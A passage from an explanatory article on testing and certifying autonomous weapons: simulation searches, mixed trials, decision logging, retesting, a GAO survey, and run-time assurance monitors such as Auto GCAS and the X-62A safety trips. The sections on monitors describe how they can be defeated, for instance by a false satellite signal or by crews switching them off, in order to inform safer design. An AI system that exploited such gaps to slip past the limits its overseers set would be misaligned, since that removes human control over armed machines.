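| 4 | 1,750 m | A | 1,500 and 1,750 m |
| 5 | 1,625 m | A | 1,500 and 1,625 m |

Each run halves the remaining gap, so seven more narrow it to about one metre. The search takes 14 simulations, counting the two runs at the ends. Trying every metre would take about 4,000.

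Suppose the vehicle switches roads when the gun is 1,540 metres away. Any planner that responds to danger has to switch somewhere, so this isn't a fault in itself. But if the vehicle's sensors can misplace a gun by 100 metres, its choice is unpredictable whenever the gun is between 1,440 and 1,640 metres away. This may not matter if both roads are acceptable. If route B goes through the village, though, testers have found a 200-metre range in which sensor error determines whether an armed vehicle drives past people's homes.

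Each extra condition multiplies the number of simulations needed. To see how fog moves the boundary, testers could repeat the search at ten densities of fog, which takes 140 simulations. With six conditions, they would need 1.4 million simulations to search along one condition at every combination of ten settings for the other five. A computer that runs ten simulations a second would take 39 hours to finish, or 44 years if there were ten conditions.

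For larger problems, the search program has to use earlier results to choose what to simulate next. If it has access to the planner's scores, it can favour changes that bring the scores of the two best routes closer together. If it has access only to the chosen route, it can simulate missions that fall between two similar ones that ended in different choices. Both methods spend little time on missions where the choice is never in doubt.

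A midpoint search can also miss a boundary. For example, a ridge might hide the gun from the vehicle's camera when the gun is between 600 and 700 metres away, so the vehicle would take route A straight past it. The search in the table would not test those distances, because it had already ruled out everything below 1,000 metres. Testers need to run some tests at random distances to have a chance of finding such pockets. Like designed experiments, a midpoint search does not give a failure rate.

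### Real vehicles in simulated battles

Computer simulation leaves out the physical vehicle, with its worn tyres and dirty camera lens. The guidebook recommends combining live, virtual and constructive testing. In live testing, real people use real equipment. In virtual testing, real people use a simulator, and in constructive testing, the people are simulated too.

Testers might drive the real vehicle around a range while a computer adds simulated shellfire, enemy tanks and a village to its sensor data. A human operator supervises from the actual control station, and nobody is in danger if the vehicle chooses badly. The DOT&E manual recommends tests that mix real and simulated elements for exploring failures safely, and tells testers to check how accurately these tests represent both the system and its surroundings.

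How realistic a mixed trial is depends on where the computer adds simulated objects. If it sends data about a house directly to the planner, testers learn how the planner responds to houses but not whether the vehicle would have recognised one from its camera images. Putting a false image in front of the camera tests more of the vehicle but is harder to do convincingly.

CNAS wants the Pentagon to give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, including shared models of enemy threats, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. This would save money and make results easier to compare. It would also spread any error in the shared tools to every weapon that testers approve with them. For example, if the shared model understates an enemy drone's speed, several weapons may look safe from that drone when they aren't.

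CNAS also argues that safety rules for testing should account for many of these machines carrying no crew. A crash that would kill a pilot may cost an uncrewed aircraft programme only money, so testers could push the machine harder. That reasoning works for an unarmed vehicle on an empty range, but a vehicle with a loaded gun puts people outside it at risk.

### Recording why the vehicle chose

The guidebook also lists "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording the machine's internal processing as it perceives and decides. For each decision, the vehicle might log the objects it detected, its confidence level for each, the routes it considered, their scores, and what it showed the operator.

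This would help testers catch the vehicle that crosses a minefield unharmed, because its log would record "field, no mines" where testers know there are mines. If testers found a dozen such mistakes in the logs of 299 successful drives, the usual count would still give a demonstrated reliability of 0.99, even though the vehicle had been lucky in about one drive in 25.

Logs can also show whether a bad choice came from faulty perception, reasoning or selection, so that engineers know what to repair.

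Testers can record a system's intermediate steps only if engineers design for this from the start. A planner with separate steps for detecting objects, estimating danger and scoring routes produces something to record at each step. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may contain no figure for danger. The army therefore has to ask for access before it signs a contract. The Department of Defense manual tells test organisations to seek contract terms that give them the developers' training data and models. CNAS recommends similar terms, partly to avoid "hidden AI", components that testers and users do not know about.

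### Field trials, one task at a time

A programme can then move to trials with ordinary soldiers. The guidebook's methods include task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for particular tasks rather than for everything it might do. They might first certify the vehicle to plan routes across open country in daylight, with one operator supervising no more than two vehicles. Certification for towns and darkness would come later, if at all.

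With a narrow certificate, evaluators need less evidence and operators know when to check most carefully. Under the directive, commanders must use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' testing and certification. But a vehicle can leave its certified conditions halfway through a mission, for example when the sun sets or the only open road turns towards a town. A machine may have to detect the change. One way to do this is run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor takes over before the vehicle breaks a set limit.

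### Retesting after an update

The directive calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, and for retesting after changes. These aims conflict because an engineer may correct a planner in an afternoon, but repeating its 299 test drives takes a month.

Testers can use recorded missions to check new software faster. If they have stored the sensor data behind 10,000 earlier decisions, they can run the new software on that data and see which decisions change. If 60 change, an officer who spends a minute on each can review them in an hour, whereas reviewing all 10,000 would take 167 hours. The directive encourages automated methods like this whenever they are feasible.

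Replaying old missions cannot show what would have happened after the new software made a different choice. If the new software turns left where the old software turned right, the recording contains only what the vehicle saw on the right-hand road. Testers still need simulation or a real drive to see what happens after the left turn.

A weapon can also need retesting when its software has not changed, for example if snow covers the roads or the enemy starts painting its trucks like ambulances. The DOT&E manual requires programmes to plan for monitoring in service and to decide in advance what will trigger new tests. It also expects testers to support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version of the software. Returning to an earlier version makes sense if an update introduced the fault, but less so if the army made the update to counter an enemy trick, because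 the old version would be vulnerable to that trick again.

### Adding the evidence together

By this stage a programme may have thousands of simulations, some mixed trials, a few hundred real drives and many logs. The guidebook recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that the evidence supports a stated claim about the system in use. To write one, the programme's staff must explain why, for example, success in a simulator should count as evidence about a real road.

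A claim can have many kinds of evidence behind it and still be weakly supported. For example, it might depend on three conditions: the simulator matches the real world, the planner chooses well in the simulator, and troops will receive the same software that testers examined. If officials are 95% sure of each condition, they can be only about 85% sure that all three hold. With ten such conditions, the figure could be as low as 50%.

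Evidence is stronger when separate tests check the same thing, but simulation and field trials can miss the same case, just as separately written programs can. For example, the simulation and the trials might both leave out civilians who run towards the vehicle instead of away from it. An assurance case is useful mainly if somebody uses it to look for such shared omissions. Programme staff under pressure may instead use it to present a decision they have already made.

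The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the office responsible for both guidebooks, says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

The United Kingdom's rules cover AI across defence, not only in weapons, with scrutiny in proportion to risk. The Ministry of Defence set them out in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They apply to software that plans an operation for a commander, which the American directive excludes because it is not a weapon. The United States gives most autonomous weapons their own senior review.

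### What a survey of ten projects found

The best recent evidence on whether programmes follow their instructions comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy. That policy overlaps with weapons testing because its tenets include verifying systems and monitoring them in use.

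GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, with purposes that included identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
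| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The first number is probably the least alarming of the three, although it sounds the worst, because a team that has found risks may have looked harder than one that has not. The second is more worrying. Testers work from requirements, so a principle left out of the requirements may never be tested. The third matters for gathering evidence over a system's life. Without monitoring after deployment, nobody will know when the system's old test results stop applying.

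These numbers can't support broad conclusions. GAO selected the ten projects itself, and the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Even in a random sample of ten, three answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, most respondents reported taking at least first steps towards setting up oversight and applying the tenets.

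GAO's findings about the supporting offices are firmer because they do not depend on a sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February. Its working council, where different parts of the department share problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of those parts said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap.

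Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority over the meetings, and that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. The department nevertheless agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a formal charter and to address the division's staffing needs. KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published. The department's January 2026 strategy, which puts speed first, is a more telling sign. GAO argues that responsible practice also helps with speed, because troops adopt a system faster when they have good reason to trust it.

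### Cuts to the operational test office

DOT&E has also lost staff. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that this work was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

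The cut does not stop operational testing, because the armed services' test agencies plan and run the trials. DOT&E checks their work. Under the 2023 directive, it approves the operational test plans for autonomous weapons in the largest programmes and others it oversees, evaluates whether those weapons have met the standard for realistic testing, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. An independent check can look redundant until it finds something the first testers missed, so it is hard to tell whether the office was duplicating the services' work and could lose people without much harm.

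DOT&E's independence matters more now that the other central offices answer to the official responsible for developing new technology. The developmental test office is part of research and engineering, and the department moved its chief AI office there in August 2025. DOT&E is outside that chain of command. It also has to write the missing procedures for testing weapons trained by reinforcement learning.

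## The case for limiting what the system can do

Until DOT&E writes procedures for testing planners that learned by trial and error, an army could use such a planner without relying on it for safety. Engineers would put a much simpler program between the planner and the vehicle's steering, brakes and gun, and let it override the planner. If the simple program can keep the vehicle out of hospital grounds whatever the planner chooses, testers can concentrate on proving that the simple program works.

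Engineers call this run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a way to certify autonomous controllers soon, before anyone can fully verify them.

### How the back-up takes over

The untrusted program, here the vehicle's planning and driving software, is the primary controller. A monitor checks each action it proposes. A back-up controller can perform only a few simple manoeuvres, such as braking to a stop. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

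1. The primary controller proposes an action, such as driving on at the same speed.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle would be a moment later if it took that action.
3. The monitor predicts what would happen if the back-up took over from there.
4. If the back-up could still keep the vehicle within its limits, the proposed action goes ahead. If not, the back-up takes over immediately.

The monitor has to predict what the vehicle will do because a vehicle can be within its limits now but already certain to break them. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time.

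Suppose the armed vehicle is driving towards the edge of the hospital grounds at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The brakes take half a second to engage, during which the vehicle covers 10 metres. They then slow it by 4 metres per second every second, so it stops after another 5 seconds. Its average speed while braking is 10 metres per second, so it covers another 50 metres, for a total of 60. If its navigation can be wrong by 15 metres, the back-up has to take over when the edge appears to be 75 metres away, because the edge may be only 60 metres away.

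Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a faster vehicle needs much more room:

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m | 32.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m | 75 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 112.5 m | 127.5 m | 142.5 m |

Some back-ups change the proposed action as little as possible instead of taking over completely. For example, when the edge appears to be 40 metres away, the vehicle can still stop in time from about 12 metres per second, so the system could let it keep moving at up to that speed. This is smoother than a complete switch but usually takes more computing. With a complete switch, the vehicle may lurch between driving and braking if the planner regains control too soon and directs it towards the hospital again. To prevent this, engineers can keep the back-up in control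 until, say, the operator approves a new route.

The back-up also has to leave the vehicle somewhere it can safely stay. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps in circles over a clear area. In a war, stopping may leave the vehicle in front of enemy guns. Engineers could instead have a simpler program finish the mission, for instance by following a fixed route that an officer has already checked.

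### What testers gain

Testers can verify the monitor without judging how well the planner pursues its mission. Hobbs and colleagues say this work does not get harder as the planner becomes more complex, and testers need not repeat it when the planner changes. An army that releases a new planner every month would still need to test how well each version chooses routes, but the evidence that the vehicle stays out of hospital grounds would still hold as long as the vehicle, monitor and back-up stayed the same.

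Proofs are most useful for prohibitions, because trials are such a slow way to show that a system obeys them. Showing by trials alone that a system commits no more than one violation in 10,000 missions takes nearly 30,000 drives without a failure. A proof could replace most of those drives if its assumptions were correct.

A monitor does not make a bad planner useful, because a vehicle that keeps choosing the hospital route and stopping at the edge will never reach the hill. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. They also advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller could do the job or when engineers can test the primary one exhaustively. A monitor adds cost, parts that can fail, and openings for a cyberattack.

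### What a proof about the monitor covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a design or program meets its specification in every case its model allows, whereas a test covers only the cases testers run.

The braking example is simple enough to prove by hand. From a speed of v metres per second, the vehicle needs v²/8 metres to stop once the brakes take hold, where 8 is twice the braking rate. If d is the distance left to the edge, then:

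spare room = d − v²/8

While the vehicle brakes, its distance to the edge, d, shrinks at v metres per second. The stopping distance, v²/8, shrinks at the same rate, because 2v × 4 / 8 = v. The spare room, d − v²/8, therefore stays constant. If it was zero or more when the brakes took hold, the vehicle will stop before crossing the edge. In the example, the vehicle has 50 metres left at 20 metres per second, so its spare room is zero. A second later it has covered 18 metres and slowed to 16 metres per second. It has 32 metres left, which equals its stopping distance at that speed.

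This argument covers every speed and distance, but only for a vehicle that behaves like the model. Even if the mathematics is correct, the assumption about the brakes could be wrong. On wet ground, they might slow the vehicle by only 2 metres per second every second, so it would need 110 metres to stop. If the back-up took over at 75 metres, the vehicle would end up 35 metres inside the hospital grounds, even with perfect navigation.

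Engineers can make such assumptions explicit through assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part's guarantee holds only under stated conditions. For example, the navigation unit might guarantee accuracy to within 15 metres if nobody interferes with its satellite signal, and the brakes might guarantee their stopping power on dry ground. The monitor's guarantee would depend on both. Testers would then know to try the brakes in mud and the navigation under jamming. An enemy who used a false satellite signal to shift the vehicle's apparent position by 200 metres could defeat the monitor without touching its software.

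Engineers can also base the proof on the worst conditions they expect. If they assume the weaker braking, the switching point moves from 75 to 125 metres. The vehicle then stays out of the grounds in wet weather as well, but on a dry road it brakes 50 metres earlier than it needs to.

If the monitor checks only points half a second apart on the vehicle's predicted path, those points are 10 metres apart at 20 metres per second, and the path could cut across a corner of the grounds between them. Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn a proven design into software, and these may go unnoticed unless they verify the software too.

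A proof also can't show that the specification requires the right behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. They also ask "who checks the checker?" A second monitor would itself need checking, so engineers who favour switching completely to the back-up try to keep the switching rules and manoeuvres simple enough to verify directly.

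### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force already uses run-time assurance in fighters, with a human pilot as the primary controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up, and compares that path with the terrain. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system levels the wings and pulls up.

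In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

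The U.S. Air Force reports that tests ending in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. These results demonstrate a reliability of about 0.998 at 95% confidence if the pull-ups were independent, but only 0.97 if each flight counts as one trial. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system, so it is not neutral, but this is still a much stronger record than a simulation could provide.

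The designers gave "do no harm" and "do not interfere" priority over preventing collisions. To find out when an automatic pull-up would feel like interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided to let the system step in only when it had less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. They also prevented it from stepping in during landings, or when a system it depended on had failed. Without such checks, a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

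Auto GCAS shows that a simple back-up can protect people from a controller that nobody can verify, since nobody can prove that a pilot will stay conscious. But its task suits this method unusually well. The system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. Mountains don't move, and almost any pilot would want to avoid hitting one. The edge of a marked hospital is a similarly fixed limit, but a rule about whom to shoot can't be drawn on a map.

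### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The Air Force has also put limits on software that learned to fly. Its Test Pilot School tries out flight controls on the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to The Air Current, the aircraft has a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

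The school left the safety trips unchanged when it installed machine-learning controllers in 2022. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, called the controllers "completely unproven robots" but said that every test had been low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The U.S. Air Force says that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other and that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers switched between flying programs in minutes during other tests on the aircraft.

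More demanding tests followed in 2026. In February, Lockheed Martin announced flights in which an AI program manoeuvred to evade missiles (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*). In April, another program used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, but not how many the program attempted or whether the safety system ended any attempts.

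Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that researchers also tested stronger safety constraints, meant to keep AI systems within limits set by their operators, but gives no results. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that an AI program was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet under human supervision.

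These flights are good evidence that engineers can test an unproven controller without putting the aircraft at much extra risk. They are weaker evidence about a weapon in service, because a program could stay within all 200 limits and still lose the dogfight or intercept the wrong aircraft. The X-62A also has a trained pilot in the cockpit as a final back-up, which an uncrewed weapon would not have.

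### Limits that engineers can write down

Philip Breedlove, a retired general who once commanded NATO's forces in Europe, told The Cipher Brief that there were no truly autonomous weapons, only weapons that people launch into "human-designated areas and situations". A monitor could enforce some of those restrictions. Some proposals for new international law would make similar limits compulsory, but an army can adopt them as engineering measures without waiting for a treaty. For the armed vehicle, they might look like this:

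| Limit | What the monitor needs to measure | What the back-up does |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within three kilometres of the crossroads | Position | Stops the vehicle |
| Do not fire after noon | Time | Locks the gun |
| Do not exceed 20 metres per second | Speed | Brakes |
| Do not fire without the operator's current permission | Whether the permission is valid | Locks the gun |
| Fire only at armoured vehicles | What the target is | Locks the gun |

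For the first four limits, the monitor needs a position reading, a clock, a speedometer and a valid signal from the operator. Any of these can fail, but testers can measure their accuracy and reliability without deciding what counts as a good mission. Richard and colleagues think limits like these are narrow enough that testing might still support claims about them.

The fifth limit is much harder to enforce because the monitor must be able to recognise an armoured vehicle, which is one of the abilities in doubt. Some weapons avoid part of this problem because their sensors respond only to a narrow kind of signal. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, so it will not target a bus that emits none, but it could still attack a radar beside a school.

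The rule "do not hit civilians" is harder still, because the monitor would have to tell a soldier from a farmer and then predict where the farmer will be when the shell lands. Engineers could substitute a rule that is easier to measure, such as "do not fire within 300 metres of a building on the map". This would protect people at home but not families fleeing along an open road, and it would also stop the vehicle firing at a tank parked in the village. Engineers could prove that the vehicle obeys the substitute rule, but that would not prove that it spares civilians.

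A limit on area also lets the system use the lane through the village, unless somebody bans that lane. If officers ban every route they would object to, they have done much of the planning themselves.

### When the monitor makes the same mistake

A monitor that uses the main system's sensors may repeat that system's errors. Suppose the vehicle's image classifier mistakes one bus in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle. If the monitor relies on the same classifier, it will miss all of those mistakes. If it has its own sensor and catches 99 in 100 of them, the rate falls to one bus in 100,000.

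That improvement depends on the two sensors failing independently. A heat sensor might correct a camera error caused by shadows, but thick smoke or dust could affect both sensors. Separately written programs have failed together, and separate sensors might too. Testers would have to measure how often the monitor misses the cases the classifier gets wrong, instead of multiplying two error rates from ordinary trials.

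This objection is serious when a monitor is used to recognise targets, but weaker for limits on time and area. A camera's errors do not affect a clock, and engineers can check satellite navigation against readings from the vehicle's wheels and motion sensors, which also helps to detect a false satellite signal.

### When the back-up takes over needlessly

A monitor can fail by missing a real danger or by reacting to one that does not exist. Larger safety margins reduce missed dangers but cause more needless interventions. Hobbs and colleagues contrast fighters with lifts. Lift designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on someone, because passengers can usually take the stairs. In a fighter, a needless manoeuvre can interrupt a mission.

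Suppose the monitor has a 1% chance of stopping the armed vehicle needlessly at each of ten points on its route. If these stops are independent, about 9.6% of missions will include at least one. If every stop ends the mission, an army that wants 90% of missions to succeed has almost no room left for failures caused by the planner's mistakes.

The harm the back-up can do also depends on what it blocks. When it stops a vehicle from firing at a truck that might not be a target, there may be time to ask the operator. But a ship may be lost if the back-up stops its gun from firing at a real missile.

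Operators may respond to false alarms by switching the monitor off. The pilot who thought a single mistake would make pilots turn a system off was talking about Auto GCAS, which pilots can turn off or set to smaller safety margins for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that having an off switch helped pilots trust it. On a weapon, the same switch would let a frustrated crew remove a protection that officials had relied on when they certified the weapon. Without a switch, a crew under fire might be unable to move a vehicle that the monitor had wrongly stopped. A compromise would be to let the crew override the limit on movement but not the lock on the gun.

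### When the safety net makes operators careless

The Department of Defense guidebook lists greater user confidence among the benefits of run-time assurance. That confidence is a benefit only if operators remember which dangers the monitor covers. An operator who knows that the vehicle can't enter marked hospital grounds may stop looking for unmarked sites, such as a clinic that opened in a school the day before.

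In the earlier model of a shelled town, 30% of the machine's choices were bad, and bad choices got past the careful operator 6% of the time. Now add a monitor that blocks 60% of bad routes, and assume that the operator is equally likely to catch any of the rest:

| Monitor | Share of remaining bad routes the operator catches | Bad routes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | 6% |
| Yes | 80% | 2.4% |
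| Yes | 50% | 6% |
| Yes | 30% | 8.4% |

The monitor prevents more than half of the remaining bad decisions if the operator stays careful, but if the operator relaxes enough to catch only 30%, the team does worse than it did without the monitor. The added figures are also invented. A monitor that reliably blocks the worst routes could still be worth having even if the total number of bad decisions rises.

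Auto GCAS's record of saves does not show whether pilots took more risks once they had the system, so it can't settle whether operators relax this much. Testers could test this by giving only some crews a monitor, then planting bad routes that the monitor does not cover, such as one past a school missing from the map.

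## Two opposite conclusions from incomplete certification

Every way of testing an autonomous weapon leaves gaps. For example, testers could plant bad routes to find out whether a monitor makes crews careless, but this could take months, and by then the army might have new software. Some people conclude that armies should field such weapons early and learn from using them, others that states should prohibit or restrict weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough.

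### What waiting costs

In this example with invented figures, sending the armed vehicle up a dangerous road in place of soldiers would save three soldiers' lives a month, but its mistakes would kill two other people a month. After ten more months of testing, engineers would know how to reduce those deaths to one every two months. The table gives the lives saved minus the deaths the vehicle causes.

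| Length of the war | Field now and learn nothing | Field now and make the same repairs after ten months | Test for ten months, then field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| 24 months | 24 | 45 | 35 |

The case for fielding the vehicle early depends heavily on how much an army learns from combat. If engineers learn as much from combat as they would from testing, fielding it now saves ten more lives than waiting, however long the war lasts. If they learn nothing from combat, waiting is better in any war longer than about 17 months.

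The argument for fielding the vehicle now also depends on the figure of two deaths a month, which incomplete testing leaves uncertain. If the vehicle killed four people a month, fielding it now would increase deaths from the start. The calculation also treats soldiers' and villagers' deaths as interchangeable. The law of war does not let an army attack civilians to spare its own troops, and the villagers have not consented to the experiment.

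### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon is organising itself to field autonomous weapons early. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and assigned a team called Project Agincourt to build it. The team has a year to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

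Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. They added that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They want to move buying decisions closer to front-line units and let commanders in the Pacific and Europe choose different weapons. The letter sets no date for operational testing to begin.

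There is a good argument for this approach. No test range has a real enemy trying to jam the radio, or operators who have gone three nights without sleep. Combat can also produce far more trials. Testers running ten drives a day would need more than eight years to complete the roughly 30,000 missions, while an army flying 1,000 drone missions a day would need about a month.

Cheap weapons are also easier to abandon. An army that buys 500 each of six designs can drop the worst two, but after spending ten years and billions of dollars on a single design, it has strong reasons to explain away that design's failures.

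Combat results are well suited to finding designs that fail often, but rare mistakes are much harder to compare. If one drone succeeds in 60% of missions and another in 50%, about 390 missions with each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one drone attacks the wrong thing once in 1,000 missions and another once in 2,000, an army would need about 47,000 missions with each for the same chance. The worse drone would make about 47 wrong attacks during those missions, which on a test range would only be recorded as errors.

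West and Strasiser issued a further memo on 30 November. They want the new command to reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027 and planned to nominate its commander by 7 January. Vincent reports that creating such a command requires legislation, but under the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

The memo also gives the command's approved mission, which includes building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost to use. The mission statement does not mention unintended engagements, which other Pentagon rules cover. But a command that judged weapons mainly by cost could rate a drone highly even if some of the trucks it destroyed belonged to farmers.

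### Delay as a recorded risk

Officials who approve weapons usually have more to fear from an accident than from a delay. If a new gun shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators will ask who approved it, but an official who keeps the gun in testing may never hear about the soldiers who died because they didn't have it.

Hegseth tried to correct this in a 28 September memo on counter-drone systems, whether or not they are autonomous. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office.

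When tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, goes further by directing officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

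Recording the drawbacks of delay is sensible because officials cannot weigh them if nobody mentions them. But the main provisions make refusing a request more work than approving it. An official with 40 requests to review can approve one with a signature but must write a long justification to refuse it. An even-handed rule would also require officials to record what they had not tested when they approved a request.

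Counter-drone weapons are among the better candidates for early approval. Like the Phalanx, many of them have a narrow task and plenty of practice targets, and a drone flying at a barracks leaves little time to decide. According to the memo, an army succeeds only when properly trained operators can use a system lawfully and safely, not when it has merely bought or tested one. The memo's reasoning does not apply unchanged to a vehicle that hunts tanks beside a village, because delaying its approval would do less harm, and that harm is less certain.

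### How far Ukraine has gone

Supporters of early fielding often point to Ukraine, which has had to develop weapons while fighting an invasion. Its practice is more cautious than the term "killer robots" suggests. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites experts who say that drone operators increasingly assign tasks to groups of aircraft instead of flying each one by hand. Manufacturers expect that reconnaissance drones will fly without an operator but that people will still decide whether to strike. Operators still control ground robots during missions.

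Some of this autonomy doesn't involve choosing targets. If a pilot picks out a tank and the drone keeps aiming at it after jamming cuts the radio link, the drone's record can show whether the aiming software works under jamming, but it provides little evidence about whether software could have picked out the tank.

Activists cited by the Associated Press in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that armed drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in a few cases in conflict zones, but not yet widely. Outsiders find it hard to check such claims, since a video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the truck. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

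Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence that an army can improve drones quickly during a war, but not yet that it can safely let them choose their targets.

### What combat records leave out

To learn from combat, an army needs to know what happened on each mission, and often it doesn't. Suppose it launches 1,000 drones and 600 send back video to the end. The videos show 480 hits on valid targets, a success rate of 80%. Nobody knows what the other 400 did, so the true rate could be anywhere from 48%, if they all failed, to 88%, if they all succeeded. Those 400 are also unlikely to be typical, because the jamming that cut their video may have affected their navigation too, and some may have hit a farmhouse.

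Wrong attacks are especially easy to miss. The people who could report one may be dead or on the other side of the front line, and an operator who believed the target was military will log a success. If an army records only one in five of its wrong attacks, 29,956 missions with none on record demonstrate a rate no higher than one in 2,000, rather than one in 10,000.

Commanders also choose which weapon to send where, and this can make the better weapon look worse:

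| | Success in open country | Success in towns | Share of missions in towns | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 80% | 40% | 10% | 76% |
| Drone B | 85% | 45% | 80% | 53% |

Drone B performs better than Drone A in both places, but its overall record is much worse because commanders gave it the hard missions. An army that looked only at the overall records would expand its use of A and cut B. Analysts can correct for this if somebody has recorded the conditions of each mission, but soldiers under fire may not have time to do that.

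Old results also become unreliable when the enemy adapts. If a drone succeeds in 80% of missions for two months, and a new decoy cuts that to 30% in the third, its three-month average is still 63%. Using only the latest month gives a more accurate figure for current performance, but from a third of the data. Hegseth named Project Agincourt after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

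Combat evidence still has value, because a manufacturer learns more from a week of real jamming than from another month on the range. But armies get that knowledge only if they plan for it, with recorders that survive a crash, analysts who are free to report bad news, and people who inspect what the weapon hit. The Pentagon has halved the office that checks its operational testing, which makes it harder to believe that careful study will follow early fielding.

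### The Red Cross's case for limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, draws the opposite conclusion from the same gaps in testing. Since 2021, it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the legal reasoning.

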